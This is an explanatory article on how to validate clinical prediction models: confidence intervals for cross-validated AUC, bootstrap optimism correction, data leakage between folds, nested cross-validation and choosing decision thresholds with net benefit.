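The usual interval keeps only the first term. If a₂ and a₃ are each just 0.5% of a₁, the true variance is 2.5 times the value used for the interval, which makes the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.6. In the simulation, the variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, which also makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.6.

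Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues work around this with a form of nested cross-validation that requires about 1,000 times as many model fits. In a version of the same simulation, it cut the miss rate from 28% to 13%. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to do better when there are more patients per input and when the model penalises large weights more heavily. But with a plain linear regression and ten observations per input, the usual intervals still missed about 15% of the time instead of 10%.

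The AUC has a similar problem. DeLong's method leaves out the variation from refitting, and O'Connell and Speiser find the same omission in a later method designed for cross-validated AUCs. The missing part can be positive or negative for the AUC, so an interval can be too wide or too narrow. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, the missing part was 45% of the main variance for another measure, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome.

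### The spread across folds

Many papers report the average AUC followed by the standard deviation of the fold AUCs, which would be 0.90 ± 0.055 in the invented study. The 0.055 describes how much the AUC varies between groups of 60 patients, although it looks like a margin of error.

This figure depends on the number of folds. For the same patients and recipe, chance alone should give a standard deviation of about 0.06 with five folds and about 0.09 with ten folds of 30 patients. A standard deviation calculated from five values is also imprecise. If the true figure is 0.06 and the folds are independent, the calculated one will fall between 0.02 and 0.10 in 95% of studies.

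*Predicting Primary Refractory Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma*, which compares models that predict which lymphomas will resist treatment, shows how this can mislead. Gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, had a mean AUC of 0.712. Its standard deviation across folds was 0.049, compared with 0.087 for a random forest, and the paper concludes that gradient boosting performed most consistently. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance when there are only a handful of folds. In another analysis, the 95% interval for gradient boosting ran from 0.577 to 0.835, which is a far better indication of how little the study could establish.

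Some researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by dividing the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds, then adding and subtracting 1.96 times the result from the average. For the invented study, this gives 0.85 to 0.95. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested this calculation on about 2,000 public datasets and found that the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

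Part of the shortfall comes from the multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. With five values it should be 2.78. Using 1.96 would give only 88% coverage even if the five folds were independent. Correlation between the folds probably explains much of the rest. Roth found that skipping the division by the square root raised coverage to about 87%, but few researchers do this.

### Repeating the splits adds no patients

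If the researchers shuffle the 300 patients and start again, they will get a slightly different AUC, perhaps 0.89 or 0.91. Many teams repeat the whole procedure 10 or 100 times and average the results. O'Connell and Speiser worked out what this achieves:

variance of the estimate = sampling variance + split noise / number of repetitions

Repeating cross-validation with different random folds reduces split noise, which comes from the way the patients happened to fall into folds. It does not reduce sampling variance, which comes from having these 300 patients rather than another 300.

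Suppose sampling variance alone would give a standard error of 0.025, and the split noise has a standard deviation of 0.010. A single run then has a standard error of 0.027, and the average of 100 runs has one of 0.025. A team that used only the spread of its 100 results would calculate a standard error of 0.001 and might report an interval of 0.898 to 0.902. That interval reflects the variation from reshuffling the same patients and almost none of the uncertainty about performance in new patients.

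Repeating the cross-validation is still worthwhile because it makes the result depend less on one arbitrary shuffle and removes the temptation to keep shuffling until a good number appears.

O'Connell and Speiser also compared ways of splitting the data. K-fold cross-validation, where K is the number of folds, uses every patient equally often for testing and equally often for fitting. Repeated random splits test some patients more than others, which adds noise. For measures that average over patients, O'Connell and Speiser found that using more folds does not raise the main part of the variance, although many textbooks warn that more folds raise the variance because the models share more patients. Under ordinary conditions, leave-one-out cross-validation, which makes each patient a fold, has the smallest variance.

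The AUC behaves differently because it compares pairs of patients. Each fold in the invented study contains 12 × 48 = 576 pairs of a case and a control, so averaging the five fold AUCs uses 2,880 of the 14,400 possible pairs. Ten folds would use only 1,440. In simulations with 250, 500 and 1,000 observations, the AUC varied less with five-fold cross-validation than with ten-fold.

Paired K-fold cross-validation includes the missing pairs. The researchers divide the cases and the controls into five groups each, then hold out every combination of one case group and one control group. This takes 25 models instead of 5, but it compares all 14,400 pairs, each with both patients scored by the same model. Leave-pair-out cross-validation is the extreme version, holding out one case and one control at a time. It has no split noise, but the invented study would need 14,400 models.

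### Averaging fold AUCs or pooling the scores

Pooling is another way to use all the pairs without fitting more models. The researchers can put all 300 held-out scores in one list and calculate a single AUC. This compares 11,520 pairs in which the case and the control got their scores from different models. Those comparisons are fair only if a score of 0.4 means the same thing in every model.

Scores from different folds are often not comparable, because most models learn the prevalence in their fitting data and shift all their scores accordingly. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, showed how this biases the pooled AUC when the folds are unbalanced. If one fold contains many cases, the other folds contain fewer, so a model fitted to them tends to give low scores. The fold with the most cases therefore tends to get the lowest scores.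 On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, pooled ten-fold cross-validation could give values below 0.3.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, because each fold holds only one patient and the AUC can only be computed by pooling scores across folds. Consider a useless model that ignores the patient and gives everyone the prevalence in its fitting data. Leaving out a case from the invented cohort leaves 59 cases among the other 299 patients, so the left-out case scores 0.197. Leaving out a control leaves 60 cases, so the control scores 0.201. Every control outranks every case, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this effect persists across many kinds of model and can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings.

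Stratified folds remove most of the problem. In the invented study, each set of 240 patients has exactly 48 cases, so the prevalence is the same in every set. Parker and colleagues found that even small leftover imbalances can matter in small cohorts where the patients' measurements are weak predictors and the score depends mostly on the learned prevalence.

With balanced folds and enough data, pooling and averaging give similar results. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of what people's eye movements reveal about them, calculated 565 results both ways. The median difference was 0.002 and the largest was 0.051. When the researchers shuffled the labels for native and non-native readers, the pooled AUC averaged 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced folds but only 0.41 with unbalanced ones.

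*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) points out that the average AUC across folds varies a lot when the folds are small, and that a fold without any cases has no AUC. Averaging over stratified folds is still a safer default than pooling predictions, and a study with too few cases for stratified folds can use leave-pair-out cross-validation. A paper that does pool should say so and show that its folds were balanced.

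### Holding out one group of patients

A simpler method is to fit a model to 240 patients, test it on the other 60 and deploy that same model. The AUC then describes the deployed model, and an ordinary confidence interval for a fixed model applies. If the researchers refit the model to all 300 patients before deploying it, they lose this advantage.

A single split gives a less precise estimate. The 60 patients in the test group include only 12 cases, so the standard error is about 0.06, and the model never learns from those 60 patients. In the simulations by Bates and colleagues, intervals from a split of 80% for fitting and 20% for testing were usually about twice as wide as the standard cross-validation intervals. *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, a simulation based on gene activity in head and neck tumours, also found that a single split gave more variable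 AUCs than the other methods it tried, while K-fold cross-validation was stable.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two approaches. They fit a model to one part of the data and test it on the rest, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate for that model. They then make many other random splits and fit and test a model on each. The spread of those results, after allowing for chance error in each test, shows how much the true performance varies from one model to the next. The final estimate is a weighted average:

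estimate = (own test result / σ² + average of all splits / τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the model's own test result, and τ is the standard deviation of true performance between models. Suppose the model scores 0.84 on its own 60 test patients with σ = 0.06, the average over all splits is 0.90, and τ = 0.03. The model's own result gets a weight of 20%, and the estimate is 0.89. If true performance varied more between models, the model's own result would get more weight.

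In simulations with 150 observations, including some that used the AUC, this estimate was at least as accurate as both the plain held-out result and the cross-validation average. The 95% intervals for the AUC contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time, closer to the target but still below it. The method also applies to the model fitted to part of the data, so a team that wants to use it as intended must deploy that model instead of the sixth, which is fitted to all the data.

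### Subtracting the optimism with a bootstrap

The bootstrap can also estimate how a model fitted to all 300 patients will perform, by measuring its optimism and subtracting it:

1. Fit the model to all 300 patients and score the same patients. Suppose this gives an AUC of 0.96, which is too high.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of 300 patients. On average, it contains about 190 different patients.
3. Fit a new model to this sample. Suppose its AUC is 0.97 in the sample and 0.91 in the original 300 patients. The difference, 0.06, is its optimism.
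4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times and average the optimism.
5. Subtract the average from the first AUC. If the average is 0.06, the corrected AUC is 0.90.

The method uses every patient's data, and it works well for traditional regression models with a modest number of inputs. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* describes a single split as relatively imprecise and recommends this method and two variants instead.

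Optimism correction can fail badly for models that memorise patients. In step 3, the original 300 patients include the roughly 190 used to fit the new model, so they are not an independent test. Suppose a worthless model gives a score of 1 to every case used to fit it, 0 to every control used to fit it, and a random score in between to everyone else. Its AUC is 1 in the patients used to fit it and 0.5 in new patients. In step 3, its AUC in the original 300 is about 0.93, because it can misrank a case and a control only when neither was used to fit it. The estimated optimism is therefore 0.07, and the corrected AUC is 0.93. Five-fold cross-validation would correctly give 0.5.

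Real models are less extreme, but Coley, Liao and colleagues found an error in the same direction (*Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, 2023). They fitted random forests to 9.6 million mental health visits to predict suicide within 90 days, then checked each validation method's estimate against 3.8 million later visits.

| Method | Estimated AUC | AUC in later visits |
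|---|---|---|
| Single held-out half | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Bootstrap optimism correction | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The AUC measured later had an interval of 0.77 to 0.85. The estimates from cross-validation and the held-out half were compatible with it, but the bootstrap estimate was too high. With millions of visits available, the model built from half of them had as good an AUC later as the model built from all of them.

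A corrected AUC also needs a confidence interval, which could again refer to either the recipe's average performance or the final model's performance. In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) showed that two established bootstrap intervals reflect the variation relevant to the recipe's average performance. They developed a new interval for the final model. In simulations, it generally came closer to the intended coverage, but it requires a bootstrap within each bootstrap sample.

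They also examined an approximation that takes less computation, using only the several hundred values of optimism from step 3. The researchers subtract each value from the first AUC of 0.96 and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works about as well when there are many cases per input, but the interval can be too narrow when there are few. The invented study has 60 cases and possibly hundreds of inputs, so the approximation would suit it poorly.

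### Every fold comes from the same hospital

All of these methods reuse the same 300 patients. Suppose the hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, and the model learns to recognise images from that machine and score them higher. Every fold contains patients from that machine, so this shortcut raises the AUC in all five test folds, and the five AUCs are similar. If the hospital's expert panel tends to overlook a certain kind of tumour, the labels in all five folds are wrong in the same way, and cross-validation will overstate the AUC of a model that overlooks it too.

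Agreement between folds therefore shows only that the recipe is stable within this cohort. Even 1,000 repetitions with nearly identical results wouldn't show how the score performs on another hospital's scanners, or on patients referred for different reasons. *Model validation in machine learning* makes the same point about cohorts from several centres. If patients from every centre appear in every fold, the result doesn't reliably estimate performance at a new centre, so researchers must hold out whole centres instead. The invented study has only one hospital, so no way of dividing its 300 patients can test the score anywhere else.

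## How does information leak between folds and inflate the score?

Even for new patients at the same hospital, the cross-validated AUC of 0.90 is a fair estimate only if the 60 patients in each test fold had no influence on the model that scores them. Leakage occurs when information from the test patients reaches the model, or affects the choice of model, before the test. Most leaks are accidental, and they often come from a step that the researchers carried out once on all 300 patients before dividing them into folds. Relying on marks from the hospital's scanner is a different problem from leakage, because the hospital's next patients will have those marks too.

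### Choosing inputs before splitting

Suppose the hospital records 1,000 measurements per patient and the researchers want to keep the 50 that differ most between cases and controls. If they choose the 50 using all 300 patients before running five-fold cross-validation, every test patient's data has already influenced the choice of inputs.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman show how much damage this can do in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, using data that contain no signal at all. shiina18 (2019), in *wrong cv*, reproduces the passage and reruns the experiment, which has three steps:

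1. Generate 50 samples, half in each of two classes, with 5,000 features that are random numbers unrelated to the class.
2. Keep the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 samples.
3. Using only those 100 features, cross-validate a classifier that gives each sample the class of the most similar sample in the fitting data.

On new samples, any classifier would be wrong 50% of the time. Over 50 repetitions, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

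The best 100 of 5,000 random features all have a correlation of about 0.33 or more with the class, positive or negative, by chance. These correlations also hold in the test fold, because its samples helped to select the features. A left-out sample therefore tends to resemble its own class on those 100 features, so the classifier usually labels it correctly. The correlations disappear in new samples.

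Choosing the features again within each fold, using only the training samples, prevents this leak. In shiina18's five-fold rerun, the error was 1.8% when features were selected before splitting and 52.8% when they were selected inside the folds. The excess over 50% probably comes from unbalanced folds, a bias that Parker and colleagues described.

This mistake alone could produce the invented study's result. If none of the 1,000 measurements was related to the disease, and the researchers used all 300 patients to pick the 50 that differed most between people with and without it, a simple weighted sum of those 50 would have a cross-validated AUC of about 0.9, even though its true AUC would be 0.5.

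Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same flaw in published cancer research. In a dataset of 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, a rule with only three genes had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% when they selected genes using all the samples. When they repeated the selection inside each of ten folds, the error was about 15%. For 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes, the error rose from zero to about 5%. According to the textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, selecting genes using all the samples could still give zero error in one case after Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the class labels.

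Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) report an even larger effect in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*. They used a public dataset of gene activity in the blood of 59 people, 40 of whom had Parkinson's disease, and kept 50 of 22,277 gene probes. Choosing the probes using all 59 people gave an AUC of 0.998, while choosing them using only the training data in each fold gave 0.711. With so few people, the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval 0.10 to 0.48).

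When inputs are selected inside the folds, each fold may use different ones, and the differences show how unstable the selection is. Fox and Monette (2026), in *Cross-validating model selection*, generated 1,000 observations with 100 noise predictors and ran ten-fold cross-validation. Many predictors were selected in only one or two folds. Three were selected in all ten, although they were also noise, because any two sets of fitting data share most of their observations. An input selected in every fold may therefore still reflect a chance pattern in the cohort.

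### Scaling and filling gaps before splitting

Researchers often fill in missing values and rescale each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate the means from all 300 patients, those means include data from the test patients.

This leak is usually much smaller because the calculation doesn't use the diagnoses. In the invented study, the mean of all 300 patients would typically differ from the mean of the 240 fitting patients by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the score is a weighted sum, using the wrong mean shifts every test-fold patient's score by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

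Researchers disagree about whether steps that ignore the labels are safe before splitting. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman accept screening of this kind, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) challenges that advice. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested this kind of screening on the Parkinson's blood data and found no inflation, with AUCs of 0.485 when they screened on everyone and 0.483 when they screened inside the folds. But the test was weak, because the penalty in their model had shrunk every weight to zero in the full data, and a model that gives everyone the same score can't benefit from a leak. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, the effect may be small in a large, uniform sample but can matter when folds are small, or when researchers fill in missing values or correct for differences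 between batches of samples.

Using the diagnosis to fill in missing values is far more dangerous. Replacing a case's missing blood value with the average among cases puts information about the diagnosis into the model's input.

Researchers can prevent this leak with little extra work by calculating the means, standard deviations and filled-in values from the fitting patients only and applying them unchanged to the test fold. In *A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection*, Tokdar, Agarwal and Chatterjee (2026) avoided the issue in one of their datasets of brain recordings by rescaling each short segment with its own mean and standard deviation, so no statistic passed from one segment to another.

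### Several records from one patient

A medical dataset may contain many slices of one scan, cells from one blood smear, or segments of one recording. If researchers assign records to folds at random, the same person can be in both the fitting data and the test fold. Suppose the invented hospital had two images of each patient and split them into five random folds. For about four in five test images, the same patient's other image would be in the fitting data. The model could recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis it had learned.

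Several teams have scored the same data both ways. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* covers depression and electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. *EMFE* (2026) reports figures from two earlier studies of malaria in blood cells, by Rajaraman and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* is about predicting a number rather than making a diagnosis.

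| Task | Measure | Split by record | Split by patient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease from voice | AUC | 0.892 | 0.693 | Datta and Miranda Soberanis |
| Depression from EEG segments | AUC | 0.9996 | 0.939 | *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* |
| Malaria in blood cells (Rajaraman) | Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.9% | *EMFE* |
| Malaria in blood cells (Yu) | Accuracy | 96.9% | 78.0% | *EMFE* |
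| Blood pressure from heart tracings | Correlation | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.37 | *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* |

The drop varies widely even between the two malaria studies, so there is no standard correction for published figures. In the depression study, the share of misordered pairs rises from 0.04% to 6.1%, even though its AUC drop looks the mildest. In the voice study, the model and the number of folds stayed the same and only the grouping changed. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.09 to 0.33, because only eight people did not have the disease.

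In the depression study, researchers also tested the mechanism directly by training a model only to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified, which gave an AUC of 1.000. Recognising people was therefore enough to produce a perfect score, although the AUC of 0.939 for unfamiliar people suggests that the recordings also contain real signs of depression.

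Extra records add much less information than their number suggests. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an approximate formula for how many independent records a dataset is worth:

effective number = records / (1 + (records per patient − 1) × correlation within a patient)

Tokdar and colleagues cut recordings from 27 people into 300 segments per person, 8,100 in all. If segments from the same person had a correlation of 0.6, the 8,100 segments would carry only about as much information as 45 independent ones.

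The remedy is to assign patients to folds and keep all of a patient's records together. Five folds still need only five models, while leaving out one patient at a time needs one model per patient, which means 32 for the voice data and 300 for the invented study. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that shuffling the rows before repeating the procedure does not produce new folds with GroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn software, because it ignores row order. They shuffled the rows ten times and got the same folds every time.

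Splitting by record is correct when the score will be used on people whose earlier records were used to train the model. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of a personalised EEG model that learns from a patient's earlier recordings to interpret later ones. A diagnostic score for new patients needs a split by patient.

The leak also occurs in less obvious forms:

- **Paired organs.** *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) deals with photographs of the retina, where a random split can put a patient's two eyes on opposite sides.
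- **Duplicate files.** Public collections sometimes contain the same recording twice. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, several models reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left duplicates in. They recommend comparing the signals themselves, since file names may differ, and then splitting by patient.
- **Copied cases.** Some teams copy cases until the two groups are the same size. If the invented study's researchers made four copies of each case before splitting, about 99% of the case copies in a test fold would have a twin in the fitting data.
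- **Examples in a prompt.** *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used language models to rate shared decision-making in children's medical appointments, with labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers excluded the recording that the model was rating, but two patients had two recordings each. For 3 of the 21 recordings, the prompt included an example from the same patient.

### How common are these leaks?

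In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued leakage across 17 scientific fields. According to Datta and Miranda Soberanis, the most common forms in the catalogue are preprocessing on the full dataset and dependence between the fitting and test data.

Some of the best evidence of leakage comes from brain imaging. Wen and colleagues reviewed studies that used neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans and found that more than half may have had leakage. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* describes that review and a later study by Yağış and colleagues, in which splitting brain scans by slice inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

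Reviewers can often say only that a study may have had leakage, because many papers do not describe how they split their data. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a later review, found that about 31% of studies divided scans into slices or patches, and that few of those using neural networks on these slices or patches reported keeping all of a person's images on the same side of the split.

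Researchers also pick up habits from earlier papers that used the same dataset. A standard malaria benchmark has 27,558 cell images from about 200 patients' slides. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split it by cell, even though every file name includes the slide's identifier.

### Tuning settings and reporting the winner

Most models have settings that someone must choose, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Researchers often try many settings, compare their cross-validated AUCs, and report the highest. That AUC is partly due to luck, just as the best of 20 models in the earlier example looked better than it was. The test patients' results helped to choose the settings, even though their data did not help to fit the models that scored them.

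*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* treats this as a milder bias than selecting genes on the full dataset. The bias is larger when the candidates differ more. Suppose 20 settings of the invented model are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. The highest-scoring setting will look about 0.01 better than it is, compared with about 0.03 for the 20 models in the earlier example, whose errors were less closely correlated.

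Picking the method with the lowest cross-validated error also makes performance look better than it is. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* cross-validated ten classification methods, some with several settings, on gene data with randomly shuffled labels. No method could work on such data, yet the median lowest error was 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. The prostate result shows the bias more clearly, because guessing there would be wrong about half the time. In the colon data, most samples were tumours, so always answering "tumour" would be wrong only about 35% of the time.

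Reporting the best fold is worse. In the invented study, it would mean reporting an AUC of 0.97 for a recipe that averages 0.90. With a standard error of 0.06 per fold, chance alone will put the best of five folds about 0.07 above the average.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps choosing and testing apart by putting one cross-validation inside another. The inner loop chooses the settings, and the outer loop tests the result. For the invented study with 20 possible settings, it works like this:

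1. Hold out an outer fold of 60 patients.
2. Divide the other 240 into five inner folds of 48. For each setting, fit five models to 192 patients each and average their AUCs on the inner folds.
3. Take the setting with the highest average and fit a model with it to all 240 patients.
4. Use that model to score the 60 held-out patients.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five outer AUCs.

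Each outer fold needs 5 × 20 = 100 inner models and one more to score the held-out patients. The total is 505, from the general formula:

models = outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

To produce the model they will deploy, the researchers run steps 2 and 3 on all 300 patients, which means training another 101 models. The outer AUC estimates how well this whole procedure performs, including the choice of settings. It is normal for the chosen settings to differ between outer folds. If patients have several records each, both loops must split by patient. Otherwise the inner loop will favour settings that help the model recognise individual patients.

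| Procedure for 300 patients | Models fitted, before the shipped one |
|---|---|
| Five-fold, fixed plan | 5 |
| Five-fold, split by patient, fixed plan | 5 |
| Leave one patient out, fixed plan | 300 |
| Five-fold, choosing among 20 settings, no separate test | 100 |
| Nested, five outer and five inner folds, 20 settings | 505 |

### When is the second loop worth its cost?

Nested cross-validation is slower than ordinary tuning. If each model takes an hour to fit, it takes 21 days instead of 4. It is also noisy. With only 60 cases, each inner fold contains nine or ten, so the choice of setting is erratic, and the outer AUC varies more than it would for a fixed model. Datta and Miranda Soberanis cite a 2019 paper by Vabalas and colleagues for the related point that cross-validated estimates from small samples have large errors.

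Going back to a single loop doesn't remove the noise. The single-loop AUC is an equally uncertain estimate of performance in new patients, and it also tends to be too high. It is better to reduce the number of choices. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends limiting the search to plausible settings, and notes that in a small dataset a modest, stable procedure may be more credible than an extensive search that selects different settings from fold to fold.

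Nesting is unnecessary if the researchers fixed the whole plan before looking at the data. For example, they might decide in advance to use logistic regression with six measurements from earlier studies and a set penalty. Plain five-fold cross-validation then gives an estimate that isn't inflated, and they fit only five models. Plain cross-validation isn't enough if they developed the plan by exploring the same 300 patients. Even with a fixed plan, they must calculate means and fill in missing values using only the training data in each round. Nesting is also unnecessary if they have a large, untouched test set and use it only once.

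In other cases the second loop may change little. Fox and Monette compared the two approaches by predicting which of 753 surveyed women had paid work. The selection procedure kept the same five of seven inputs in every fold, and the estimated error was 33% with or without selection inside the folds. This is expected when a few strong inputs stand out in a fairly large sample. By contrast, the second loop is worth the computing time in a study with 60 cases and 1,000 candidate inputs.

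### Using one test set many times

A separate test set can leak information even if none of its patients is used to fit the model. This happens when researchers test a model, change the inputs, test again on the same patients, and keep the changes that improved the result. Each decision carries a little information from the test patients into the model. Choosing the decision threshold on the test patients does the same.

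Suppose ten equally good versions of a model are tested on the same 60 patients, and each AUC has a standard error of about 0.06. If the errors in these AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the highest AUC will be about 0.04 too high, or about 0.07 too high if there are 100 versions. With 600 patients, the excess for 100 versions would fall to about 0.02.

Nested cross-validation does not prevent an inflated score if researchers keep redesigning the procedure after seeing the outer AUC. They can avoid this by freezing the model before opening the test set and using that set only once. If they have already changed the model because of the test results, the test set has become a tuning set, and they need new patients for the test.

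### Checking for a leak

A good general check is to shuffle the diagnoses and rerun the entire analysis, including any selection of inputs. The AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, information is leaking somewhere.

To expose this leak, researchers must shuffle diagnoses between patients and give all of a patient's recordings the same new label. A model that recognises patients will then still score well. If researchers shuffle the labels of individual recordings instead, one patient's recordings will have conflicting diagnoses, so recognising the patient will no longer help the model. The AUC will fall to 0.5 even though the same patients are in the training and test sets. Shuffling doesn't reliably detect overuse of the test set, because the team's earlier decisions are already part of the analysis. Detecting that requires a record of how many versions the team tested,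 or a fresh set of patients.

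## How should the decision threshold be chosen?

Even without leakage, a doctor can't tell from an AUC of 0.90 at what score to act. The best threshold depends on what follows when a patient is flagged. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the cut-off for a test should depend on whether the doctor is concerned with harm to health, financial costs or the information the test provides. Many researchers still choose the threshold with a statistical formula that ignores what happens to the patients.

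### Weighing harm against benefit

Suppose a patient has a probability p of disease, and a doctor must decide whether to act, perhaps by operating or by ordering a biopsy. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, compared with not acting, and H the harm of acting on a patient who doesn't. On average, acting does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

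act when p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on how large H is compared with B. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. One in ten patients with a 10% risk has the disease, so this threshold means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive.

The benefit must account for the treatment's effectiveness and its side effects. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. They treat a heart attack and a side effect as equally bad. Among 100 people who would have a heart attack without the drug, it prevents 10 heart attacks and causes one side effect, so B is 9. Among 100 people who would not have one, it only causes the side effect, so H is 1 and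 the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, B would be 19 and the threshold would drop to 5%, with no change in the score.

The formula needs a true probability, so it works directly only on a calibrated score.

### The range of thresholds for ADNEX

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant using nine predictors, including the woman's age, the level of the protein CA125 in her blood, and the tumour's appearance on ultrasound. Doctors can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, or to decide whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre.

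In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) worked out a threshold for a model for detecting cancer in women with tumours. They roughly estimated that death or severe illness would follow in 95% of women whose cancer the model misses, 15% of those whose cancer it catches, and 5% of those who have unnecessary surgery for a benign tumour. They assumed no harm from leaving a benign tumour alone. The benefit of catching a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of a false alarm is 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, doctors would accept up to 16 unnecessary operations to catch one cancer.

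The accuracy of the calculated threshold depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Wynants and colleagues point out that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for patients who need it. If a long waiting list doubled the harm of a false positive from 5 to 10, the threshold would rise to 10/90, or 11%.

Doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from different countries what threshold they considered reasonable, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A doctor who uses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one who uses 40% accepts 1.5. These two doctors would send very different numbers of women to advanced surgery, even though the model and its AUC are the same.

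Wynants and colleagues calculated the sensitivity and specificity of ADNEX at several thresholds in a group of women, 41% of whom had cancer. The threshold determines the values in the second column below.

| Threshold | False positives accepted per true positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16 | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 9 | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | 4 | 93% | 80% |
| 31% | 2.2 | 88% | 85% |
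| 41% | 1.4 | 83% | 88% |
| 50% | 1 | 76% | 90% |

The sensitivity of ADNEX ranges from 76% to 98% in this table, so a published sensitivity means little without its threshold. Wynants and colleagues say researchers quite often omit the threshold.

A single threshold may not suit every patient. In Vickers and colleagues' example of prostate biopsy, a doctor might want a lower threshold for a patient with young children who is very worried about cancer, and a higher one for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. When there is time to talk, Wynants and colleagues would rather give patients their estimated risk than a label of "high" or "low", so that patients can apply their own threshold. Emergency departments usually need a fixed rule.

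This approach requires someone to put numbers on outcomes such as a missed cancer, usually with poor data. Wynants and colleagues accept that reliable estimates are rare and may not carry over to another place or time. But every threshold implies some ratio of harm to benefit, whether or not anyone has thought about it. When good estimates are lacking, researchers can ask clinicians for the highest and lowest ratios they would accept, as Van Calster and colleagues did, and test the score across that range.

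### Net benefit and the decision curve

Net benefit uses the same ratio to judge how well a score performs. It counts the true positives, subtracts the false positives after scaling them down by their relative harm, and divides by the number of patients tested. For a threshold probability t and N patients:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes the weight on false positives as an exchange rate that reflects a clinical judgment. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 0.1/0.9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

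In the invented study, a patient's risk of disease reaches 10% at a score 0.46 standard deviations above the controls' average. Flagging everyone at or above that score finds 55 of the 60 cases and flags 78 of the 240 controls, for a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.68. The net benefit is:

55/300 − (78/300) × (1/9) = 0.154

A net benefit of 0.154 is equivalent to finding 15.4 cases per 100 patients with no false positives. A perfect test would have a net benefit of 0.20, equal to the prevalence.

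The score should also have a higher net benefit than the two policies that don't use it. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everybody finds all 60 cases but also flags all 240 controls, so its net benefit is 60/300 − (240/300) × (1/9) = 0.111. Multiplying the difference between the score's 0.154 and this 0.111 by nine converts it to interventions avoided. Compared with acting on everyone, using the score is equivalent to sparing 38 of every 100 patients an unnecessary intervention without missing any cases.

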